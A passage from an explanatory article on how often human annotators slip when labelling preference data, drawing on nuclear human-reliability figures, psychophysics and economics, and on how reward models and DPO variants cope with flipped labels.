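|---|---|---|
| Forgetting to replug a pin on an electronic module | 1 / 15,200 | 0.008% |
| Skipping an instruction in a written procedure | 0 / 2,010 | 0.011% |
| Choosing the wrong control on a panel, with similar ones in reach | 7 / 8,058 | 0.089% |
| Skipping a step in a frequently performed sequence | 3 / 3,067 | 0.10% |
| Failing to detect an alarm in simulator training | 4 / 1,872 | 0.21% |
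| Checking an indicator wrongly in simulator training | 3 / 870 | 0.34% |

The highest of these rates is more than 40 times the lowest, so different tasks do not share a minimum error rate even under favourable conditions. The replugging task involved highly trained workers and a favourable ergonomic design. Errors were about eleven times as frequent when workers chose between similar controls, which is closer to choosing between two buttons on a labelling screen. The first four rows come from event reports at German plants, and the true values of those rates could be higher because, as Xing and colleagues note, workers may have corrected some errors before anyone reported them.

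As with the Korean counts, the row with no errors has a nonzero rate, 0.011 percent, which is equivalent to counting about a quarter of an error.

The NRC staff used these data to set the starting error rates in IDHEAS-ECA for situations where nothing is wrong. They chose 1 in 10,000 for detecting information and for carrying out an action, and 1 in 1,000 for understanding, for deciding and for coordinating between teams. For detection, the staff took error rates from 12 sources and adjusted them to resemble ideal conditions. For example, they divided a rate by 5 if the person had worked without a colleague's check, and by 5 to 10 if the task might have been complex. The lower ends of the adjusted ranges averaged 1.4 in 10,000, and the staff settled on 1 in 10,000.

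Before adjustment, only two of the 12 sources gave a rate as low as 0.01 percent, and both of those rates were engineers' judgements. The lowest rate measured from actual performance was 0.05 percent, for military operators reading meters. The NRC's minimum for detection is a fifth of that, and the gap depends on the adjustment factors. Xing and colleagues warn that nobody had independently verified the entries in their draft tables.

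### Two errors in 107 emergencies

In a 2022 paper, *Statistical evidence of minimum human error probability for an emergency event*, Kim, Choi and colleagues tried to base a minimum error rate on data. They had little earlier work to build on. One earlier justification for a minimum of 1 in 100,000 relied on the rate at which men in their 40s and 50s die of heart failure, about 1 in a million per hour.

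The researchers looked for a kind of error that standard methods mostly leave out. Operators following a procedure sometimes operate equipment that the procedure does not mention, for instance because training has made it a habit. This is usually harmless. In 107 simulated emergencies totaling 2,362 minutes, it made the plant less safe twice. One crew stopped a safety-injection pump while the plant was injecting emergency coolant, and another opened a release valve connected to a damaged steam generator.

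Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these two events and estimated a normal rate of 0.00044 harmful operations per minute, and a rate about 26 times higher when an inexperienced crew faced a scenario with conflicting goals. These figures imply that the normal rate is based on one event in about 2,270 minutes of observation and the higher rate on one event in about 90 minutes. A single event is compatible with a true rate anywhere from a fortieth of the estimate to more than five times it.

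Next they allowed for the chance that someone would notice the error and correct it. Where the crew had more than eight hours to spare, they assumed that colleagues would miss it half the time, because the crews had caught one of the two errors. They also assumed that the shift's technical advisor would miss it 5 percent of the time and the next shift 3.4 percent of the time. Together these give

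0.00044 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.034 ≈ 0.00000038 per minute.

The minimum error probability is about 1 in 90,000 for a simple 30-minute task and twice that for a complex 60-minute task. A new and challenging situation multiplies these probabilities by 26, to 0.03–0.06 percent.

The result is close to the traditional 1 in 100,000, but it only weakly confirms that figure. Without recovery, 30 minutes at the normal rate would give 1.3 percent, so assumptions about recovery lower the estimate more than a thousandfold. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator data were too sparse, that they chose the model's variables by expert judgement, and that the model's statistical significance was weak. They also say that the rules behind the advisor's 5 percent have no empirical basis, and that treating every harmful operation as a direct cause of failure is a strong assumption.

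The study provides even less evidence about slips. Kim and colleagues found no harmful operations unrelated to the task at hand, such as slips, and the two causes they identified, inexperience and conflicting goals, suggest mistakes rather than slips. Their minimum is an estimate of how often a crew takes an action it intended but that was wrong, and nobody catches it in time.

### Why a floor is hard to measure

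More data would help, but measuring a low error rate takes a great deal of it. If a person's true error rate is p, the chance of making no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so after n trials with no errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/n.

When an annotator makes no errors in 1,594 checks, the result therefore rules out only error rates above 3/1,594, or 0.19 percent. German workers read 2,010 instructions without skipping any, so the upper bound on their skip rate is 0.15 percent, which is 13 times the rate in IDTABLE-21. The table gives a central estimate, while 3/n gives the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data. Both figures are legitimate, but anyone who needs assurance that errors are rare has to use the higher one.

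Showing that a slip rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a slip. At one minute per pair, that is 500 hours of labelling, long enough for fatigue and boredom to change the rate. Even an annotator with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, would probably fail the test, because they would make 1.5 slips on average over those trials and have only a 22 percent chance of making none. Pooling many annotators makes the test quicker, but the result is then an average that may hide a few people who slip much more often.

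The test also needs an answer key, and people make errors in those too. If the key is wrong for 1 pair in 1,000, it will produce about 30 false slips in 30,000 pairs, while an annotator who slips once in 10,000 pairs will make only about 3 real ones. Rereading all the disputed pairs would identify most of the false slips, but someone would have to decide what the annotator would have said on a careful reading, which is easy only for pairs with an obvious answer.

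Even a perfect test of this kind could not establish a floor, which is a lower limit on the slip rate, because a long run without errors only sets an upper limit. A run with a few errors shows that the rate was above zero under those conditions, but a better screen or a slower pace might still reduce it. The most direct evidence for a floor would be a series of improvements in which the rate eventually stopped falling, with enough trials at each stage to tell a real plateau from chance. None of the sources behind the nuclear limits contains such a series.

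### Whether slips are irreducible

One view is that some rate of slips is inherent to people. Attention and memory fluctuate even without distractions, and licensed operators still misread indicators despite having procedures, colleagues and years of training, which is consistent with Reason's claim that errors cannot be eradicated. Speech is perhaps the best example. Xing and colleagues list about 2 errors per 1,000 words in ordinary speech, which adults have practised since childhood and which involves no interface that could cause the errors.

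The rates of some errors also seem unaffected by conditions. In an experiment by Altmann and colleagues, which Xing and colleagues include in their data, people carried out a memorized sequence of steps on a computer. After interruptions of about 22 seconds, they lost their place in 14 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent without an interruption. But they carried out the correct step wrongly in 2 percent of cases however long the interruption was. Similarly, many studies found that time pressure had no effect on errors in carrying out actions, although it increased errors of detection and judgement.

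The opposing view is that every measured error rate is specific to a task and an interface, both of which people can redesign. The same experiment supports this, since avoiding interruptions removed most of the errors in which people lost their place. Pilots reading aircraft dials under acceleration misread 7 percent in good light and 50 percent in near darkness. German maintenance workers forgot a step in a memorized sequence once in 1,470 opportunities when they performed the task often and once in 48 when they performed it rarely. Each of these two rates is based on a single error, so the 30-fold difference is very uncertain, but a higher rate for the rarely performed task is unsurprising.

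Redesign can also make a particular slip impossible. A labelling tool that never swapped the responses would prevent labellers from clicking the wrong side out of habit, though it might create other problems, such as a bias towards one side. Undo and confirmation steps can catch some other slips.

The insensitive errors are limited evidence for a fixed rate, because a rate that does not respond to interruptions may still respond to larger buttons or more practice. And if people had one basic slip rate, it could be no higher than the lowest rate anyone has measured. Workers forgot to replug the pin about 1 time in 15,200, while speakers make an error about once in 500 words. A basic rate low enough to fit the pin errors would explain very little of the error in speech, and the rest would depend on the task.

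Both views allow for a slip rate that never reaches zero, but they disagree about whether a single number describes the slips that remain. The evidence is against a single number. It supports a floor only in the more modest sense that some slips will probably remain on a given task after every practical improvement, at a rate that differs between tasks. The nuclear limits are not measurements of this floor but conventions that keep analysts from trusting their own models too much.

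The NRC's starting values give a rough guess at the floor for an easy preference label. Detecting the deciding detail and clicking the intended side each have a lowest error probability of 0.01 percent, or 0.02 percent together. Those values assume that a colleague checks the work. Reversing the NRC's fivefold adjustment for an unchecked task gives 0.1 percent for an annotator who works alone. The NRC staff used that adjustment for detection, so applying it to the click is questionable, and the total omits errors in comparing the responses. Still, it suggests that careful design might cut the working figure of 0.3 percent by about two-thirds. SPAR-H's multiplier for extra time gave a lower figure, 0.03 percent.

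A labelling company could test whether the slip rate is closer to 0.1 percent or 0.03 percent by giving well-rested annotators 10,000 easy pairs on the best screen it can build, then comparing their answers with a carefully checked key. It should expect about 10 slips at the higher rate and about 3 at the lower.

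## Telling slips apart from disagreement in preference data

A test with 10,000 easy pairs works because the right answers are obvious, which isn't true of most pairs in a preference dataset. If one annotator chooses B while the other annotators choose A and the reward model scores A higher, the annotator may have slipped. But the two responses may also be almost equally good, or the annotator may value something that the others don't. Some annotators have no opinion about the pair and choose only because the tool requires an answer.

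A single label seldom reveals which of these happened. Many labels together can, because the causes leave different patterns:

| Cause of the odd label | Same annotator sees the pair again | Other annotators | Pairs with a large gap in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually chooses the other response | Usually choose the other response | As common as on close pairs |
| Close call | May choose either | Split | Rare |
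| Different values, or a different reading of the instructions | Repeats the choice | Split, and each repeats their own choice | Can be common |
| No opinion | May choose either | Agree with one another if they have an opinion | Can be common |

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels do not reflect genuine preferences. They give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both will repeat their choices if they see the same pair of responses again, so checking each annotator for consistency does not expose the misunderstanding.

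### A choice formula with slips

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that an annotator prefers A as σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward gap. With slips, there are two ways for the tool to record A. The annotator may prefer A and click it, which has probability (1 − ε)σ(Δ), or prefer B and click A by a slip, which has probability ε(1 − σ(Δ)). Adding the two gives

P(A recorded) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

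If ε is 0, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. Otherwise the probability stays between ε and 1 − ε, however large the gap.

The same formula describes an annotator who sometimes answers by coin toss. If that happens with probability λ, the chance of recording A is λ/2 + (1 − λ)σ(Δ), which equals the earlier expression when λ = 2ε. An annotator who flips 1 answer in 100 therefore produces the same average pattern of labels as one who tosses a coin for 2 in 100.

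The table shows how often the tool records the lower-scoring response when ε is 1 percent:

| Reward gap Δ | Without slips | With ε = 1% | Slips as a share of these labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.4% | 3% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 12.7% | 7% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 60% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 97% |

Close calls almost disappear as the gap grows, while slips stay at 1 percent. At a gap of 8, nearly every surprising label is a slip. At a gap of 2, slips are hard to detect even with a huge dataset, because a gap of 1.93 with no slips would produce the same 12.7 percent rate of surprising labels.

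However, sincere disagreement can also make the curve level off below 100 percent. The formula assumes that all annotators share the same gap. If 1 percent of them sincerely prefer the response that everyone else finds plainly worse, the curve levels off at 99 percent even with no slips. The formula also assumes one ε for all pairs, although the slip rate is probably higher for long responses.

### Lapses in psychophysics

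Psychophysicists, who study how perception depends on physical stimuli, have dealt with this problem for decades. In a typical experiment, a pattern appears in one of two places and the observer says which. The share of correct answers starts at 50 percent, when the pattern is invisible and the observer can only guess, and rises along an S-shaped curve as the pattern gets stronger. It often levels off below 100 percent, because observers sometimes blink or press the wrong button even when the pattern is unmistakable. Psychophysicists call this shortfall the lapse rate. They use "lapse" more broadly than human reliability analysts do, for any error that does not depend on the stimulus.

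Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, write the curve as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x),

where x is the strength of the stimulus, F rises from 0 to 1, and γ is the score from pure guessing, or 0.5 with two options. Their λ is the distance between the top of the curve and 100 percent. For a two-way choice it therefore corresponds to the slip rate ε, and not to the random-response rate that λ stands for above. Setting γ to 0.5 and F to 2σ(Δ) − 1 turns their curve into the choice formula with slips.

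Researchers commonly fixed the lapse rate at zero when they fitted such curves. To show why this is risky, Wichmann and Hill describe a hypothetical observer who answers the first 49 trials at the highest intensity correctly, then blinks on the 50th and guesses wrong. The score at that intensity drops only from 100 to 98 percent, but the slope of the fitted curve falls by almost half, from 1.045 to 0.560. This happens because the original curve puts the chance of an error at that intensity close to zero. With the lapse rate fixed at zero, the only way to make the error more likely is to flatten the whole curve. When Wichmann and Hill let the lapse rate vary, the slope was 1.062, almost the same as before the blink, and the estimated lapse rate was 1.4 percent.

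They then simulated 672,000 experiments with true lapse rates between 0 and 5 percent. Fixing the rate at zero made the estimated slopes up to 30 percent too low, mostly in experiments that included very easy trials. With more data, the bias stayed the same size while the margin of error shrank, so in the largest experiments the 95 percent confidence interval often missed the true value. Letting the lapse rate vary between 0 and 6 percent nearly eliminated the bias once an experiment had 480 trials. Fixing it at a plausible value such as 2 percent worked only if the true rate was within about one percentage point of that value. A reward model that uses the plain Bradley–Terry formula in effect fixes ε at zero.

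Including a slip term keeps slips from distorting the rest of the fitted curve, but the term's fitted value is a poor measure of how often people slip. Wichmann and Hill found their fitted lapse rates inaccurate, because lapses are rare and only those on very easy trials affect the fit noticeably. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, data with few or no trials near the top of the curve contain almost no information about the lapse rate. Someone who wants to estimate ε from preference data therefore has to include obvious pairs on purpose. Datasets built mainly from close pairs are more informative about fine differences in quality, but they contain very little information about ε.

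### Trembles in economics

Economists ran into this problem in experiments on gambles. When people choose between the same two gambles twice within a short time, 15 to 30 percent of choices commonly change. A theory that assumes each person has fixed preferences predicts no changes, so economists needed a model of error before they could tell which theory fitted best.

*The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* (Harless and Camerer, 1994) compares theories of how people choose between gambles, using 23 data sets. It assumes that a person picks the less preferred gamble with a fixed probability, whatever the gambles are. Economists now call this error a tremble. The main rival, the "white noise" model, adds a random error to the person's valuation of each pair, so errors are common when two gambles are nearly equal in value and rare when one is much better. A preference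 label can be wrong because the rater slipped or because the two options were close in value.

Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, tested the two models of error on 80 people who answered the same 100 questions on two days. On the second day the questions came in a new order with left and right swapped. They fitted nine theories of preference with each kind of error. A constant error rate fitted better for many people, and white noise fitted better for many others. They concluded that looking for one model of error for everybody would be "seriously misleading".

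The constant error rate in such a model includes more than slips. For each person, the best estimate is the share of choices that the theory fails to predict, whether the person slipped or the theory was wrong about their preference. The repeated choices show how far this rate can exceed the slip rate. If slips were the only reason that answers changed, two answers would differ when exactly one was a slip, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε) for a slip rate of ε. Changes of 15 to 30 percent would then require a slip rate of 8 to 18 percent. The counts from routine tasks suggest 1 percent or less for a single easy choice, so most of the changes must have another cause.

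Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, got a better separation by combining two models. Their data came from two samples of 46 people, who each made 90 choices. In their best-fitting model, people's tastes vary from moment to moment, and people also occasionally tremble. Varying tastes can explain why someone switches between a safe gamble and a risky one, but not why anyone would choose a gamble that is worse in every respect, since no taste favours it. The tremble term has to account for those choices, so it is much closer to a slip rate than a constant error rate is when used alone.

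Loomes and colleagues also found that people slipped, or "trembled", less often as they gained experience. If annotators behave the same way, their first batches of labels contain the most slips. A slip rate measured during training would then be too high for later work and couldn't serve as a floor.

### Estimating the slip rate from labels

The most direct method is to include some pairs in which one answer is plainly worse, such as a correct reply next to one that ignores the question. The slip rate is then roughly the share of these pairs that the annotator gets wrong. For example, an annotator who makes 4 errors on 500 such pairs has an estimated ε of 0.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 2 percent.

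Obvious pairs tend to be short and easy to read, so they leave out many of the misreadings that long responses cause. Annotators may also recognise them and take extra care. Both effects make the estimated slip rate too low for ordinary work. The estimate will be too high if annotators don't know that the worse answer is false, or aren't trying. Suppose 50 annotators each label 200 obvious pairs and make 100 errors in total, an average of 1 percent. If the errors are spread evenly, at about two per person, they are probably slips. If one annotator made all 100, that person was answering at random. The average is the same either way, so a company should look at each annotator's errors separately. Wichmann and Hill treat a lapse rate above 6 percent as a sign that an experiment has gone wrong, and say that such an observer needs "extra encouragement or, possibly, replacement".

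Repeating a pair avoids the need for an answer key. If the annotator's intention stays the same and slips are independent, the share of changed answers is d = 2ε(1 − ε), and solving for the slip rate gives

ε = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

If annotators change 4 percent of their answers when they see the same pairs again, the slip rate ε is about 2 percent, assuming their intentions stay the same. But intentions may change on a close pair. At a reward gap of 2, an annotator who never slips but decides afresh each time would change 21 percent of answers, and a slip rate of 1 percent raises this only to 22 percent. Memory can reduce the number of changed answers, because an annotator who remembers choosing the left-hand response may click it again without rereading and so repeat a misreading. Repeated pairs therefore measure slips best when the better response is obvious and the repeats come several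 days apart.

People can also change their minds between sessions. *TEMAP2.R* (Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2018) presents software for true and error theory, which separates random errors from changes in what a person really prefers by repeating the same questions within a session and across sessions. Suppose that 4 percent of answers change within a session and 10 percent change between sessions. If real preferences hold steady within a session, the 4 percent implies an error rate of about 2 percent. Errors alone would then change 4 percent of answers between sessions, and real changes of preference on about 6.5 percent of the pairs would account for the rest. On a close pair, the theory's "error" can still include wavering, so it equals the slip rate only where the answer is obvious.

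Swapping the order of the two responses when a pair is repeated helps detect habits. An annotator who always clicks left looks consistent if the order stays the same, but reverses every preference when it changes. A milder bias toward the first response changes answers mainly on close pairs. But swapping can itself cause slips, as it did for the annotator who clicked left out of habit on the question about drug doses. A company that swaps the order only in its tests would overestimate the slip rate of its ordinary labels.

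Attention checks are meant to catch people who are not reading. For example, a response may contain an instruction to choose B whatever its quality. Careful people fail these checks too. With a slip rate of 1 percent, an annotator has an 18 percent chance of failing at least one check in 20, so a company that dismissed people after one failure would lose many good annotators. Someone who tosses a coin each time fails about 10 of the 20. Excluding people who fail four or more would remove fewer than 1 in 20,000 careful annotators and miss only about 1 in 800 coin-tossers. Most inattentive people are harder to identify because they read some pairs and skip others, so their failures look like a high slip rate.

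### How much disagreement slips can explain

Two annotators who intend the same answer agree on the record if neither slips or if both do. The probability is (1 − ε)² + ε², which equals 1 − 2ε(1 − ε). With a slip rate of 2 percent, they agree 96.1 percent of the time:

| Slip rate ε | Agreement between two annotators with the same intentions |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 98.0% |
| 2% | 96.1% |
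| 5% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 82.0% |

Real annotators agree much less. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the people who labelled training data for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A separate group, whose labels did not go into training, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. If slips alone explained these figures, people who knew which answer they wanted would have recorded the opposite in 16 and 13 percent of labels, respectively.

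In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reward models for AI-generated video, five annotators labeled a subset of the videos in two ways. They agreed 54.7 percent of the time when comparing two videos, and 77.3 percent of the time when judging one video at a time as a pass or a fail, for instance on whether its motion was physically plausible. The calculation above applies only to the pass-or-fail figure, which again requires a slip rate of about 13 percent if slips are the only cause of disagreement. It doesn't fit the comparison figure because the chance-corrected agreement reported in the paper implies more than two possible answers, and therefore more ways to disagree.

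Lian and colleagues blame the low agreement on comparisons between videos of similar quality, which force annotators to break ties. They also cite agreement of about 89 percent for VisionReward, an earlier project that gave annotators checklists of yes-or-no questions. Slips alone would have to occur about 6 percent of the time to explain that result. Agreement seems to improve when the question is more specific, as expected if most disagreement came from close calls and differing standards. But the projects also used different videos and annotators, which might also explain the difference.

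In reality some disagreement is genuine, and slips only add to it. If two annotators intend the same answer with probability a, the agreement on record is

d + a(1 − 2d), where d = 2ε(1 − ε).

In the InstructGPT training data, the recorded agreement between labellers was 72.6 percent. If their slip rate was 1 percent, they intended the same answer 73.5 percent of the time, and if it was 2 percent, 74.5 percent of the time. Eliminating every slip would therefore have raised agreement by only one or two percentage points, and two labellers would still have disagreed on about a quarter of the labels.

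This calculation treats slips as independent. If a confusing screen leads both annotators to click the same wrong side, they agree and the error does not show up in the agreement figures, so high agreement does not prove that slips are rare.

### Unstable answers in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked at whether people agree with themselves. They used PRISM, in which people chat with language models and score the replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. They looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

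These figures overstate how unstable the annotators were. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies, and a person may reasonably give different scores to different replies. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in a way that should have changed the rating. On the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 70.8 percent of the ratings were within 15 points of each other. Another 16.7 percent were more than 30 points apart, which is still a lot for questions with nearly the same meaning.

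For a closer look, they took the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical, and sorted them by probable cause:

| Probable cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model |
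| A fault in the measurement, such as not reading | 4 | Scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| A genuine but unsettled view | 1 | Scores of 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement |

The four measurement faults are 9 percent of the 44 cases, but this is not a slip rate, because the 44 cases include only answers that had already changed. The classification also has no separate category for slips. Ghafouri and colleagues inferred a lack of opinion partly from large swings on simple content, and a slip on an obvious item looks much the same. One annotator scored an accurate answer about geocaching 89 one time and 15 another. The annotator may have had no opinion or may have dragged a slider the wrong way once. More repetitions would help, since someone who slipped once would usually go back to the first score. The three different scores for "Hello" are harder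 to explain as slips, because at least two of them would have to be wrong.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that the annotators were just inattentive. They reply that answers also changed among people who passed attention checks, and that the changes depended on the wording and the kind of content. Attentive people also make slips, so passing attention checks does not rule slips out. The link with wording is better evidence, because wrong clicks are unlikely to depend on how a request is phrased unless the phrasing makes it easier to misread.

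When they removed the annotators with the most inconsistent ratings from PluriHarms, the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of the prompts. The less consistent half had rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Random slips could not easily change so many majorities. If five people split 3–2 and each has a slip rate of 1 percent, slips reverse the majority only about 3 percent of the time and almost never reverse a larger majority.

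The 18.6 percent does not measure how many labels were wrong, because removing any sizeable group of annotators, even one chosen at random, would overturn some close majorities. The link between consistency and severity may also partly reflect the scale, since someone who rates almost everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. And a person can sincerely hold a lenient view of harm but use the scale erratically, so removing their ratings would remove a real opinion along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so companies could not easily screen for it when hiring. They leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would produce a better reward model.

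## What reward models do with wrong labels

A company that cannot tell which of its labels are slips will usually train on all of them. Whether this matters depends more on how the slips are spread over the data than on how many there are. If they are spread evenly, the choice formula with a slip term directly predicts their effects, most of which are small at realistic slip rates.

### How slips shrink the gaps

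Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses, whose true reward gap is Δ, and each annotator slips with probability ε. The share of labels for A approaches p = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ). A plain Bradley–Terry fit settles on the gap that would produce this share without any slips:

fitted gap = ln(p / (1 − p)).

| True gap | Fitted gap, ε = 0.3% | Fitted gap, ε = 2% | Fitted gap, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
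| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.86 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 3.85 | 3.25 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 5.21 | 3.78 | 2.18 |
| 8 | 5.70 | 3.88 | 2.19 |
| Upper limit | 5.81 | 3.89 | 2.20 |

As long as ε is below one half, p rises with Δ, so the better response still gets the higher score. At one half, the labels contain no information.

At a slip rate of ε, the reward model multiplies small gaps between responses by about 1 − 2ε, which shrinks them by 4 percent when ε is 2 percent. Large gaps are capped at ln((1 − ε)/ε), because the probability that the better response is labeled as better never exceeds 1 − ε. With 10 percent slips, a response that is 4 points worse than the alternative and one that is 8 points worse both look about 2 points worse. If the first is merely unhelpful and the second is dangerous, the reward model barely separates them, so later training discourages the dangerous one only slightly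 more.

The guarantee about order covers only pairs that people compare directly. Suppose ε is 2 percent and A is 6 points better than C. Annotators compare A with C, and the fitted gap is 3.8. B is 5.9 points better than C, but annotators never compare those two directly. They compare B with D (a true gap of 3) and D with C (a true gap of 2.9). The fitted gaps for these pairs are 2.7 and 2.6, which add up to more than 5, so B scores higher than A even though A is better. It is hard to say how often such reversals happen, because real datasets are messier than this chain and a neural network also scores responses by their similarity to others.

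Slips also make close pairs more expensive to resolve. Suppose 55 percent of careful annotators would choose A. To tell this from an even split, the standard error should be no more than half of the 5-point difference, which takes 400 labels. With 10 percent slips the difference shrinks to 4 points while the random scatter stays about the same, and the job takes 625 labels. In general the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)²:

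| Slip rate ε | Labels needed, relative to no slips |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.01 |
| 2% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.56 |
| 30% | 6.25 |

At the working figure of 0.3 percent for easy labels, then, slips waste about 1 percent of a labelling budget.

### One slip on an obvious pair

A single wrong label can have a large effect that the average doesn't show. At a fitted gap of 6, a correct label adds 0.0025 to the training penalty, while a label for the wrong side adds 6.0. The slope of the penalty determines how the scores move, and at this gap one wrong label pulls the gap down as hard as 403 correct labels push it up. The ratio is e raised to the gap, which explains the ceiling. With 2 percent slips, there are 49 correct labels for every wrong one, and the two effects balance where e^gap = 49, at a gap of 3.9.

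Adding a slip term with ε = 2 percent lowers the penalty for the wrong label to −ln(0.02 + 0.96σ(−6)), or 3.8. The penalty can never exceed 3.9, even at a gap of 20. The wrong label's pull falls to about a tenth, and 44 correct labels are enough to balance it, so the fitted gap can stay at 6.

### Losses that allow for slips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), one of the first large experiments with learned rewards, already included such a term. It trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of video clips lasting one or two seconds. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. The reward model assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answered at random, which corresponds to ε = 5 percent, because raters have "a constant probability of making an error" however large the difference in reward. Psychophysicists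 allow for lapses for the same reason. The assumed 10 percent is high compared with a few tenths of a percent for a careful label, although quick judgements of moving clips may well go wrong more often.

Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model was. It applies the same −log σ penalty to the gap between the two responses' scores, so slips affect it in the same way as they affect a reward model.

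*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) describes several ways to allow for flipped labels. In the table, ℓ is the plain penalty for the label as recorded and ℓ′ is the penalty for the opposite label. The last two columns give the penalties at a gap of 6 with ε = 2 percent.

| Loss | Formula | Correct label | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | ℓ | 0.002 | 6.0 |
| With a slip term | −ln[(1 − ε)e^(−ℓ) + εe^(−ℓ′)] | 0.02 | 3.8 |
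| Conservative DPO | (1 − ε)ℓ + εℓ′ | 0.12 | 5.9 |
| Robust DPO | [(1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′] / (1 − 2ε) | −0.12 | 6.1 |

Conservative DPO is a form of label smoothing, a standard technique that treats each label as, say, 98 percent certain instead of 100 percent. The penalty for a slip is almost as large as under plain DPO. But if a pair has only one label, widening the gap always lowers the penalty under plain DPO, while under conservative DPO the penalty is lowest at a gap of 3.9 and rises beyond that. This keeps the network from becoming extremely confident about any single label, right or wrong. It also adds to the shrinkage. On an obvious pair with many labels and 2 percent slips, the fitted gap falls from 3.9 to 3.2.

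Robust DPO subtracts the opposite label's penalty instead of adding it. This raises the penalty for a single slip slightly, to 6.13, and lowers the penalty for each of the 49 correct labels to −0.12. The average over all 50 labels, calculated before rounding, is 0.002, exactly the penalty for a dataset without slips. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the resulting model's error grows at most in proportion to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of labels. Keeping this bound constant requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, the same factor as for close pairs.

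Robust DPO was tested on generating positive film reviews and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless preference data, HH-RLHF, after labels were flipped at random. Plain DPO got worse at high noise rates, and robust DPO outperformed both plain and conservative DPO. The method assumes random flips at a fixed rate, so this test favors it.

Chowdhury and colleagues also treat ε as known, and in practice choose it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. With enough labels, the slip-term loss and robust DPO settle on the same gaps, including when ε is wrong. If the true slip rate is 2 percent, the results are:

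| Assumed ε | Fitted gap when the true gap is 2 | Fitted gap when the true gap is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.86 | 3.78 |
| 1% | 1.93 | 4.36 |
| 2% | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 5% | 2.27 | No limit |

Setting ε too low leaves some of the shrinkage in place. Setting it too high is more dangerous on clear pairs. With ε at 5 percent, the formula predicts that at least 5 percent of labels will go to the worse response, however bad it is. In the data, only about 2 percent do, and widening the predicted gap always brings the formula slightly closer to that figure. This happens for every pair with a true gap above 3.4, and the predicted gap keeps growing unless something else stops it, such as ending training early or penalizing large network weights, as Christiano and colleagues did.

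The ε that performs best in cross-validation may be much larger than the slip rate, because the held-out labels, like the training labels, contain both slips and disagreement.

### Noise that varies from pair to pair

A single ε also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *RE-PO* (ICLR 2026) rejects this assumption because annotators differ in expertise and effort and instructions are inconsistent. *ROPO* (2024) gives less weight to pairs whose labels look uncertain. It cites noise levels of 20 to 40 percent in earlier studies. Those levels are far above any plausible slip rate for attentive people, so most of the noise these methods are built to handle must come from ambiguity, disagreement or carelessness.

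A more elaborate filter comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. Their method, SelectiveRM, works on labels for single responses, such as "helpful" or "not helpful", and trains as follows:

1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
2. The reward model predicts a score for every example in the batch.
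3. The program calculates a cost for matching each labelled example with each prediction. The cost is high if the texts differ or if the label and the prediction disagree.
4. It finds the cheapest overall matching that covers only part of the data, for instance 80 percent if it expects 20 percent noise.
5. The reward model learns from the matched examples and ignores the rest.

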